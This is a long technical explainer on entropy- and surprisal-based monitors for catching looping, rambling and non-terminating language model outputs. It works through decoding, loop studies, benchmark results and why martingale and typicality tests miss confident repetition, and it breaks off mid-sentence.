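# Uncertainty-based monitors for runaway and anomalous language model outputs: guarantees and limits

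## Model confidence, stopping and alarms

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. An uncertainty monitor is a rule that raises an alarm based on these probabilities, or on disagreement among several of the model's answers to the same question. Such monitors are commonly used to catch hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. The same signals might also reveal runaway outputs, which repeat a sentence or ramble until something stops them. These can happen by accident or because an attacker wrote a prompt to cause them. Runaway outputs occupy hardware until they end, so an alarm raised during generation can reduce the hardware time they use.

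### How an output grows and how it ends

The pieces of text are tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. For each token $v$ the network computes a score $z_v$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

The decoder, the program that runs the model, draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the result. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line segment divided into one piece per token, each as long as the token's probability. The most likely token has the longest piece, but the dart often lands elsewhere. Every later distribution depends on the token drawn, so one bad draw can spoil the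 rest of the text.

The number $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the decoder uses the model's own distribution. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the distribution more even. In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), the model has to continue "The Bank of Canada is expected to", and gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Typical defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026).

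Most decoders can also truncate, which means dropping unlikely tokens before the draw and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, which can admit gibberish where the distribution is sharp and discard good options where it is flat. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, presents top-p as the remedy. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, "raise" and "cut" suffice in the example, and the decoder rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. Min-p sets the cut-off relative to the most likely token. At the setting of 0.05 that La Rosa tested, a token stays in the draw only if it is at least a twentieth as probable as the most likely one. For top-p and min-p, it matters whether the decoder applies temperature before or after truncating. If it first applies a temperature of 2, "raise" and "cut" add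 up to only 0.81, which is below 0.9, so top-p also keeps "hold" in the draw.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, reported that decoding for maximum probability produces text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. Sampling from the untruncated distribution can instead pick implausible tokens. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, if these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token output will almost certainly contain at least one of them.

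An output is complete when the decoder draws the end token, which has some probability at each step like any other token. If that probability were a constant 0.01, an output would last 100 tokens on average and would almost never reach 4,096. At a constant 0.0001, about two outputs in three would still be unfinished at token 4,096. Truncation can also prevent an output from ending at a given step. If another token has a probability of 0.999, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only that token, so the decoder cannot draw the end token.

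The other way an output can stop is by reaching the token cap, a fixed length limit at which the decoder cuts it off. Non-termination means that an output reaches the cap without producing the end token, whether or not it repeats itself.

### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Surprisal measures how unexpected the token at position $t$ was, given the probability the model assigned to it. If the decoder produced token $w_t$ from the distribution $p_t$, its surprisal is

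$$s_t = -\log p_t(w_t)$$

Entropy is the surprisal to expect before the draw, averaged over all tokens with their probabilities as weights:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Perplexity summarises a stretch of $n$ tokens. It is the exponential of their average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t\Big)$$

With natural logarithms the unit of surprisal and entropy is the nat; dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

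When a model assigns probability 0.25 to each of four tokens, any token the decoder draws has a surprisal of −log 0.25 = 1.386. Because all four surprisals are equal, the entropy is also 1.386. A sequence of such choices has a perplexity of exp(1.386) = 4, which is why perplexity is usually read as the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty.

Suppose one token has probability 0.999 and another has the remaining 0.001. The likely token has a surprisal of 0.001 and the unlikely one a surprisal of 6.908. The entropy is 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 6.908, or about 0.008.

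| | Even choice among four | 0.999 on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the likeliest token | 1.386 | 0.001 |
| Surprisal of the least likely token | 1.386 | 6.908 |
| Entropy | 1.386 | 0.008 |
| Perplexity if the likeliest token comes every time | 4 | 1.001 |
| Perplexity over a very long random sample | 4 | 1.008 |

The unlikely token accounts for most of that small entropy. Spreading its probability of 0.001 evenly over 50,000 tokens would raise the entropy to about 0.019, still close to zero.

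Surprisal requires only the probability of the generated token, while entropy requires the whole distribution, which commercial interfaces often withhold. Pesaranghader and Li mention scoring the text with a separate open model instead, but this measures that model's uncertainty, which may differ from the generator's.

A builder must also decide which stage of the distribution to use. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, compute entropy from the raw logits at temperature 1, before truncation. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, use the distribution after temperature and min-p are applied. In the interest-rate example, the raw entropy is 0.90. It falls to 0.64 after top-p at 0.9, and to 0.59 if the decoder instead lowers the temperature to 0.5. A threshold that suits one of these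 distributions will not in general suit another.

### Disagreement among several answers

Token probabilities mix doubt about meaning with doubt about wording, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" split the probability even though they give the same answer. Semantic entropy, introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), is meant to separate the two. The method samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes grouping two answers together if each entails the other. A simpler variant, covered in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), uses the share of answers in each group as that group's probability. If four answers out of five agree and one contradicts them, the semantic entropy is about 0.50; if all five agree, it is zero. The method requires several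 generations for every prompt. It also compares whole answers, so it is poorly suited to stopping a single output that is already running away.

### From a number to an alarm

Entropy and surprisal vary widely from token to token. The second half of a long word is often nearly certain, while the first word of a new sentence may be hard to predict. Monitors therefore usually average these values over a sliding window of the most recent $S$ tokens, updated after each new token. The monitor flags a position if the average there lies beyond a threshold, and the first flagged position is the first alarm. A stricter rule raises an alarm only after several flagged positions in a row.

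A high-uncertainty alarm goes off when average uncertainty rises above its threshold, and a low-uncertainty alarm goes off when the average falls below its threshold. De Negri and colleagues built a low-uncertainty alarm because a model usually predicts the tokens of a loop with great confidence. Their score is 1/(1 + average entropy). It is 0.42 for a window where the model chooses among four equally likely tokens at each step, and 0.99 for a window where it gives one token a probability of 0.999 at each step.

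Window length matters a good deal. De Negri and colleagues tried windows of 8 to 2,048 tokens on open models, setting each threshold so that at most 1% of healthy validation outputs raised an alarm. On Apertus-8B, 8-token windows flagged almost none of the looping text, because healthy outputs also contain short runs of near-certainty, while 256-token windows flagged 67%. But on Llama-3.1-8B, no window length flagged more than 4% of the looping text.

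Averaging entropy over a long window delays the alarm. Suppose healthy text averages an entropy of 0.5, repeated tokens have an entropy of 0.008, and a low-uncertainty alarm triggers below 0.25. A 100-token window must then contain 51 repeated tokens before the alarm triggers.

### Wrong, repeating and unending outputs

An output can be wrong, it can repeat itself, and it can fail to end, and none of these implies the others.

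"The capital of Australia is Sydney", followed by the end token, is wrong but neither repeats nor runs on. The model may well assign high probability to every word of it. As Aboulalaâ points out about the training objective, text with high probability is typical of the language but not necessarily correct.

A search that prints "N = 41: no", "N = 42: no", "N = 43: yes" and then stops is correct, even though almost every line repeats a template. De Negri and colleagues told the language model that labelled their data to accept such enumeration as long as each line adds something new. Repetition is also correct when the prompt asks for it, for example by requesting the same sentence ten times.

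A sound proof that needs 1,500 tokens under a cap of 1,024 fails to end without being wrong or repetitive.

The share of capped outputs found to be loops varies widely between experiments. De Negri and colleagues sampled three instruction-tuned open models with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and human reviewers judged 1,001 of 1,024 capped test outputs to be loops. Ettifouri and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with a cap of 2,048 tokens. About 18 of the incorrect outputs (49%) and about 4 of the correct ones (6%) hit the cap, but only one of the 100 outputs contained a severe loop. Their measure counts only blocks of text that recur word for word and back to back, so an output that repeats an idea in different words scores close to zero.

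In La Rosa's audited sample, every capped output of Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7 was coherent text cut off by the length limit, while every one at 1.3 was degenerate. The audit covered only 152 outputs from four models, and a language model assigned the labels. Still, a team that treats its rate of capped outputs as its rate of loops could be almost right or almost entirely wrong, depending on the model, the task and the settings.

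### The timeline of a failing output

Judging alarms requires deciding which outputs count as failing. De Negri and colleagues count an output as failing if it enters a repetitive pattern that persists to the cap, and as healthy otherwise. Under this rule, an output that loops for a while and then produces the end token is healthy, so an alarm on it is false. Someone concerned only with length would count every non-terminating output as failing, whether or not it repeats.

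The onset is the first token of the failure. For a loop, this is the first token of the first cycle, even though the text does not yet show that the cycle will repeat. In the following example, an output enters a loop with a 40-token cycle, and the monitor is the one with the 100-token window and the threshold of 0.25. The example assumes that entropy drops as soon as the second cycle begins, which may not hold exactly in real loops.

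| Token | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–600 | Useful text |
| 601 | Onset: the first cycle begins |
| 641 | The second cycle begins and tokens start to repeat |
| 691 | The window average falls below 0.25: first alarm |
| 1,000 | The token cap cuts the output off |

The alarm comes 90 tokens after the onset. Stopping generation immediately would save 309 tokens, but the user would already have received two full cycles of the loop and the start of a third. An alarm at token 550 would have been an early warning.

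The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy outputs that raise at least one alarm, and the detection rate is the share of failing outputs that do. If the same monitor watches 200 healthy outputs and 10 failing ones, and 10 of the healthy outputs and 8 of the failing ones raise an alarm, its false-alarm rate is 5% and its detection rate is 80%. Because the false-alarm rate is measured per output, it can be high even when a false alarm is unlikely at any given token. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, nearly 10% of healthy 1,000-token outputs would raise one.

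The early-warning rate is the share of those 8 outputs whose first alarm comes before the onset. There are 2 such outputs, so the rate is 25%. Because the rate excludes failing outputs that raised no alarm, it can make a monitor look better than it is. A monitor that missed nine failing outputs and raised an alarm before the onset of the tenth would have an early-warning rate of 100% but a detection rate of 10%, which is why De Negri and colleagues read the two together. The early-warning rate also depends on where the annotator marks the onset. If the annotator had marked token 641, where the repetition becomes visible, an alarm at token 620 would have counted as a warning, although the loop had started 19 tokens before the alarm.

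## How loops and other runaway outputs change a model's confidence

Uncertainty is low in some runaway outputs and high in others. A low-uncertainty alarm can detect only the first kind and a high-uncertainty alarm only the second, so a builder has to know which kinds to expect.

In a verbatim loop, the model repeats the same sentence or paragraph. In a number loop, it repeats a block of digits, for instance while computing a square root to hundreds of decimal places. A model can also circle, repeating the same argument in different words each time, or ramble, adding varied text without ever producing the end token. Researchers have measured the model's confidence far better during the two kinds of loop than during circling and rambling.

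| Failure | Entropy before it | Entropy while it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | Probably raised in reasoning models | Usually falls close to zero |
| Loop of numbers | No known warning sign | Usually falls close to zero |
| Circling in different words | Unknown | Probably raised at words such as "Wait" |
| Varied rambling | Unknown | Unknown on real outputs |

### Why each repeat makes the next one more likely

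Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition affects a model's probabilities. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, gave it a sentence copied up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. These measurements show, for example, whether the second "oranges" in "I love oranges. I love oranges." is more probable than the first.

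A language model usually becomes more confident in a sentence when the sentence is repeated. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of tokens had a higher probability after a single copy than in the original sentence. This held for sentences from Wikipedia and from books, and even for strings of random tokens. Each further copy raised the average probability again, until it levelled off at a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. They attribute it to a shortcut the model has learned, which is to copy whatever followed an earlier passage when the preceding words match that passage. The shortcut is useful for names and set phrases, which recur in ordinary writing, but whole sentences rarely do. Only 0.02% of the sentences in the training corpus repeated the one before.

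Sentences that started with a higher probability saw it rise faster and reach a higher level. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it gets stuck in loops so easily.

When the decoder samples, a loop survives only if every draw continues it. Take a cycle of 40 tokens, and suppose for simplicity that each repeated token has the same probability:

| Probability of each repeated token | Average surprisal | Chance of completing another cycle |
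|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 96% |

The early repeats therefore depend partly on chance. Once the probabilities reach 0.999, the model completes about 24 more cycles on average before a sampled token breaks the pattern. When a loop lasts thousands of tokens under plain sampling, the model is nearly always confident, because loops with lower confidence have already ended.

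This argument fails for decoders that discard alternatives. Greedy decoding continues a loop as long as each repeated token is the most likely one, even if its probability is only 0.3. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the repeated token once its probability reaches 0.9. If the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over ten other tokens, the entropy of the raw distribution is 0.56, slightly more than the 0.5 assumed for healthy text in the earlier windowed-alarm example. The output would be locked in a loop, but its raw entropy would look normal to a monitor.

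### Two routes to the same low entropy

Different processes inside a model can produce the same repeated text. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, showed this with Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave the models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and had them generate up to 300 tokens by greedy decoding. The output became repetitive in 82% of cases.

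For each of these natural loops, they then built a second prompt containing only the looping sequence, written twice. The model went on copying it, which gave pairs of identical outputs, one from a loop that had arisen on its own and one from a pattern in the prompt.

In the natural loops of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probability was high and entropy low from the first cycle. In the copied loops, entropy started higher and dropped sharply after the second cycle. Both kinds ended at similarly low entropy, so a monitor cannot use entropy to distinguish them once the loop is established. The same threshold may also trigger a cycle or two later on a copied loop than on a natural one.

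Mahaut and Franzon also looked at attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token influences the next. Many heads contributed a little to the natural loops. In the copied loops, some heads favoured tokens that would have broken the pattern. Two heads were active in both conditions, but in natural loops they reached full strength only after about two cycles. Plausibly, natural loops start by some other process and copying takes over once the text contains something to copy.

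The loops above came from base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and greedy decoding selected them. Natural loops may not always be confident from the start. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes traces in which the distribution looks fairly normal when a loop begins and sharpens as the text repeats.

### LoopBench and the entropy collapse

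Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more chances to get stuck in a loop. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems designed to provoke such loops, with 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require high-precision arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots). The other four require the model to keep track of a changing state, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is telling the truth. The instructions forbid skipping steps.

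Duan and colleagues count an output as a numerical loop if a block of digits repeats back to back for more than 500 tokens in total, since no problem asks for more than 500 digits. They identify statement loops by repeated whole sentences. The table gives the share of LoopBench problems on which each of several models looped.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
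| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (open, reasoning) | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (open, reasoning) | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (open, reasoning) | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (open, no reasoning training) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (through its provider, thinking on) | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed, thinking on) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
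| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed, thinking on) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Numerical loops occurred in every model, while statement loops occurred mainly in open reasoning models. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, and the models accessed through a provider ran at its default settings. According to the paper's text, most proprietary models outside the Gemini and Claude series exceeded 15% for numerical loops, but in its table only four of those eight configurations did. The benchmark also favors prompts that tend to cause loops. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult math competition for school students, no model looped on more than 10% of the problems.

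Duan and colleagues show that when repetition begins, entropy drops towards zero and the score of the most likely token jumps. They observed this in numerical and statement loops from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. In outputs that did not loop, both quantities kept fluctuating. The evidence is plots of individual outputs, which don't show how often loops begin without these changes. If the point marked as the start of repetition is the start of the second cycle, the changes come one full cycle after the loop begins.

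Attention helps to keep the loop going. The two models attended mostly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones. When the recent tokens are all repeats, they make another repeat more likely, and the attention on them grows. The model's internal activations also converge, so that in late cycles a token's activations are almost identical to those one cycle earlier.

### Rising uncertainty before a statement loop

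Looping outputs often repeat their content before they repeat their wording. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping outputs into 200 groups by the model's internal activations, so that sentences with similar content tended to share a group. In the outputs they plot, the sequence of groups began to cycle while the sentences still differed, and verbatim repetition came later. One of the outputs that Pipis and colleagues analyse follows the same course. A small model had to pair up twelve letters into two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. It worked out several times that each word is a sorted pair, and eventually repeated that statement without end.

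The circling text is full of words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe". Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping outputs with 50 others and found that these words were most frequent just before the repetition began, which is also where the model's attention to them peaked. Entropy tends to be high at these words because a new sentence could continue in many ways.

Suppose, for illustration, that a "Wait" or a "But" has an entropy of 2 and every other token averages 0.4. A monitor's average would be 0.45 with three such words per 100 tokens and 0.56 with ten. When the text begins to repeat, the average would fall towards 0.008.

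Uncertainty can therefore rise before a loop and vanish inside it. A high-uncertainty alarm can fire before the repetition starts, but a low-uncertainty alarm can fire only afterward. A window that covers half of each phase has an average uncertainty of 0.28, which might trigger neither alarm.

The rise may be too small to use. Duan and colleagues counted words from a list of typically high-entropy tokens and did not report the average entropy of the text before a loop. Healthy reasoning also contains "Wait" wherever the model corrects a mistake. Their own method for predicting statement loops uses internal activations instead of entropy.

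Numerical loops appear to start differently. A long decimal expansion may correctly contain a run of zeros or a repeating block. Those digits fill the recent text, and the model keeps producing them after the calculation should have moved on. These loops contain no hesitant words for an alarm to detect.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues count an output as looping if any 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appears at least 20 times. The copies need not be back to back. If the units are tokens, an output that repeats a 40-token cycle meets this threshold 790 tokens after the loop starts, so the rule is better for labelling finished outputs than for stopping outputs during generation.

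One study tested open reasoning models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, with 20 outputs per problem at each of six temperatures and a cap of about 30,000 tokens. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of its outputs and the 32B version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while its teacher, the larger model whose outputs it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, with a rate of 51% on the hardest and 13% on the easiest.

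Looping became rarer as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings, but the small OpenThinker models still wrote much longer answers than their larger teacher. On LoopBench, however, numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1.0.

The two teams disagree about whether model size affects looping. Duan and colleagues report no significant link, yet in their data the looping rate within the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family falls from 62% at 7B to 56% at 14B and 50% at 32B. The Qwen3 models show no such decline. Larger models probably loop less within some families, but size is a poor guide when comparing models trained differently.

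### Two proposed causes

A student model that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of learning error that could cause the extra looping.

The first concerns a step that is hard to learn. At some point in a proof, say, the training data move on to the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and restate a known fact with probability $p$. The restatement is always the same easy action. The correct step depends on the problem, and the student cannot tell which of $n$ possible steps is the right one here. It must then use the same probabilities in every case: $q_0$ for the restatement and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the steps. Training maximises the average log-probability of the data,

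$$p \log q_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1-p}{n} \log q_i$$

which is highest when each $q$ equals the frequency of its action. This gives their Proposition 3.1:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7. The student gives each of the five steps probability 0.7/5 = 0.14, while the restatement still has probability 0.3. Greedy decoding from the student therefore chooses the restatement, and does so again if the same choice comes up and nothing else has changed. With $n = 2$, each step would have probability 0.35, so greedy decoding would still take a step, though perhaps the wrong one.

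In this account, the student is unusually uncertain when the loop starts. Its entropy over the six actions is 1.74, while the teacher's entropy over its two actions is 0.61.

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to walk through a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model went back and forth between the start and the branching point. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing a branch at random. With shorter branches, which make the correct choice easier to learn, looping almost disappeared.

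The second cause can produce loops even without a hard step. In another version of the task, the training walks tried the branches at random and returned to the start after each wrong one. The model should have learned a probability of 0.2 for every branch. Its learned probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same branch each time it returned to the start. Its first choice was unchanged on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding turned this small bias into a loop, in which the model entered its most-visited branch about 12 times on average. At the tested temperatures above zero, that average fell to about two, and nearly every walk reached the goal.

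At the branching point of such a loop, the entropy is close to the maximum for five options. If the five probabilities are 0.25, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15, the entropy is 1.60, compared with 1.61 for an even split. The steps between branching points are nearly certain, so a windowed average would fall between their near-zero entropy and the high entropy at the branching points.

A further experiment suggests that a little repetitive text in a training corpus might be enough to produce the self-reinforcement seen in real loops. In the first graph task, Pipis and colleagues replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only looped. The probability of returning to the start then climbed towards one as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. The graph tasks are much simpler than real reasoning, and the two causes remain hypotheses about large models, but the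 tasks do show that a greedy loop can continue without the model's confidence growing.

### Outputs that run on without looping

Many outputs run on without looping. In the grade-school mathematics experiment of Ettifouri and colleagues, 49% of the wrong answers and 6% of the right ones hit the cap. On average, the longest block repeated back to back took up only 2.4% of a wrong output and 0.2% of a right one. They describe the typical failure as rambling without committing to an answer.

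Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because an output cut off before it states an answer will usually count as wrong. Some of the capped outputs might have finished under a higher cap. The uncompressed model hit the cap on 28% of all problems and the compressed one on 22%, so compression does not explain the failures in this experiment. With 100 problems and a single run of each model, that difference could be chance.

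Ettifouri and colleagues simulated a drifting output with sustained high entropy, but they give no entropy figures for the real outputs that hit the cap. We therefore don't know how confident the model was while it rambled, and a builder who assumes that rambling shows up as high uncertainty is relying on intuition.

Models do not always stop when they reach the answer. Ettifouri and colleagues cite work by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, which found that in up to 52% of failures, compressed reasoning models had reached the correct answer in an intermediate step but never committed to it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern in which models wrote that they were confused, stuck or repeating themselves, or that they should ask for clarification, and then kept generating.

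Eshra and colleagues estimated how often ten open models write at least 20,000 tokens in response to random strings of about 40 tokens. They drew these strings using the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. All ten models received the same strings, and the estimates ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Ordinary users do not send such prompts, so the estimates are weak evidence of failure rates in practice.

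They also estimated how often the outputs were extremely repetitive, using a score based on the share of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences. A 20,000-token output that had been in a short verbatim loop since token 4,000 would count as extremely repetitive. For Qwen3.8-27B on one set of random prompts, 8.6% of outputs reached 20,000 tokens but only 0.09% were extremely repetitive, so at most about one in a hundred of its runaway outputs could have been an early verbatim loop. On a different set of prompts, 7.2% reached 20,000 tokens and 5.0% were extremely repetitive, so most of the long outputs there could have been loops.

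By contrast, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning rarely reached 20,000 tokens but produced extremely repetitive outputs for 5.7% of the same prompts, so nearly all of its repetitive outputs stopped before that length. Each of these figures is a single estimate, but the differences between them are large.

Raising the token cap did not let most runaway outputs finish. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 20,000 tokens on 16% of the random prompts and 100,000 tokens on 11.5%. These rates suggest that about 70% of the outputs that reached 20,000 tokens also reached 100,000.

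With a closed model, a customer whose monitor reads only the visible tokens can be left with nothing to measure. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of the random prompts. In nearly every such case, the hidden reasoning used up the whole budget and the model returned no visible text.

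## Why an alarm for high uncertainty misses confident repetition

A high-uncertainty alarm must have a threshold above the uncertainty of healthy text, which was 0.5 nats in the earlier examples, and a confident loop stays far below that level.

Builders can extend a high-uncertainty alarm to compare surprisal with entropy, or to check for uncertainty earlier in the output or in other answers to the same prompt, but most of these extensions also miss confident loops. A low-uncertainty alarm can detect the loops, but it can also go off on healthy text.

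### A running sum that averages zero

Entropy is the surprisal to expect before the draw, so a natural test is whether the surprisals that follow match it. Ettifouri and colleagues analyse a monitor of this kind. After each token it computes the increment

$$D_t = \log p_t(w_t) + H_t = H_t - s_t$$

and adds it to a running sum $M_n = D_1 + \dots + D_n$. The alarm goes off when the sum strays too far from zero.

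Suppose the decoder draws $w_t$ from $p_t$, the same distribution the monitor reads. Averaged over the possible draws, the log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_t(w_t) \mid \text{past}] = \sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v) = -H_t$$

and so the increment averages $-H_t + H_t = 0$, whatever the text so far contains. A running sum with this property is a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

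The derivation does not depend on the content of the text, so the mean is zero for a sound proof, a false statement or the fiftieth copy of a sentence. The sum drifts only if the tokens do not come from the distribution the monitor reads, for instance because a user has pasted in a passage or the decoder has a bug. The monitor therefore tests whether the sampling is consistent with the model. In a follow-up paper, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) describe the zero mean as a valid statement about sampling "but not a health signal".

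### The numbers in a loop

Take an established loop in which the repeated token has a probability of 0.999 at every step and a single alternative has the rest.

The repeated token has a surprisal of 0.001 and the distribution has an entropy of 0.008, so each repeat adds the difference, 0.007, to the sum. The alternative token would subtract 6.9 and is drawn once in 1,000 times on average, so the mean change is zero. The table compares this loop with two distributions from earlier examples.

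| Probabilities | Entropy | Increment for the likeliest token | Increment for the least likely token | Standard deviation of the sum after 1,000 such tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for each of four tokens | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.898 | 0.387 | −1.405 | 17.8 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 | −6.900 | 6.9 |

The sum moves when surprisal varies from draw to draw, so it does not measure uncertainty directly. In the table's first row, the model chooses evenly among four tokens and is much less certain than a model in a loop, yet its increments are always zero. Surprisal varies most for the ordinary distribution in the middle row.

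If the loop runs for 1,000 tokens without the alternative coming up, which happens 37% of the time, the sum rises by about 7. Whether that triggers an alarm depends on the band around zero. The monitor that Ettifouri and colleagues criticise takes its band from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. For a martingale whose increments never exceed $c$ in size, this states that

$$\Pr(|M_n| \ge b) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{b^2}{2nc^2}\right)$$

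Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $b = c\sqrt{2n\log 40}$. With $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the band extends about 86 on either side of zero, roughly twelve times what the loop adds. The band widens as the output grows, so an unbroken loop would have to run for about 155,000 tokens to cross it.

Even this comparison is too generous to the monitor, because increments of raw log-probability do not stay within 1. The logarithm has no lower limit: a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a log-probability of −6.9, and one with a probability of one in ten billion has −23. For the inequality to hold, the builder must limit the log-probability or use a larger $c$. There are several ways to do this, and all of them leave the loop undetected:

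- The builder can replace every log-probability below −1 with −1 and subtract the mean of the clipped value instead of the original one. Each repeat then adds only 0.001, and 1,000 repeats add 1 against a band of 86.
- Setting $c$ to 7 covers the increments in this loop without clipping, but it widens the band to about 600. The loop still adds 7.
- Min-p truncation at 0.05, if it is the last step before the draw, limits the increments by itself. No remaining token is more than 20 times less probable than the likeliest one, so all surprisals lie within log 20 = 3.0 of each other, and the entropy, which is their average, lies among them. The band is then about 257. But min-p also removes the alternative with probability 0.001, so the repeated token has probability 1 and adds exactly zero.

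The sum can drift, even in healthy text, if the monitor uses the raw distribution while the decoder samples from the truncated one. In the middle row of the table, top-p at 0.9 removes the least likely token. The raw entropy remains 0.90, but the average raw surprisal of the sampled tokens falls to 0.74, so the sum rises by 0.16 per token. If every token had this distribution, top-p alone would push the sum across the band for $c = 1$ after about 300 tokens and trigger the alarm.

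### The synthetic test

Ettifouri and colleagues also tested the monitor on artificial token streams, with 100 for each of four regimes: healthy text, a confident loop, sustained high uncertainty without repetition, and rising uncertainty that collapses into a loop. The monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and 42% of the confident loops.

An alarm from this monitor was therefore weak evidence that the stream was healthy. With equal numbers of healthy streams and loops, 60% of the alarms would come from healthy streams. The gap between the two alarm rates is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also fits the table above, where the sum drifts further on ordinary text than in a loop.

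Both rates are higher than expected, since a band at the 5% level should produce few alarms of either kind. Repeated checking may be one reason. The inequality covers one check at a length chosen in advance, but a monitor that recomputes the band and checks again every few tokens gives the random walk many chances to cross it. Increments larger than the assumed $c$ would also produce more alarms. Ettifouri and colleagues attribute the detected loops to a random walk that happened to cross the band.

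The paper presents the experiment as a check of the mechanism, not as a benchmark. The regimes were designed to separate monitors that use only confidence from monitors that also look for repeated text. The paper's own detector, which does both, flagged every loop and no healthy stream, but rates on real outputs could be quite different. The derivation is the stronger evidence because it applies to any model that samples from the distribution the monitor reads.

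### Typicality tests

In information theory, a long sequence counts as typical if its average surprisal is close to the average entropy. A two-sided typicality test would flag text that is too predictable as well as text that is too surprising. But it can miss loops, even though they are very predictable, because it compares surprisal with the model's entropy at the same positions, and both fall in a loop.

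Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that nearly every long text sampled from a language model is typical in this sense. If $\ell_n$ is the average surprisal of the first $n$ tokens and $h_n$ their average entropy, then for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$

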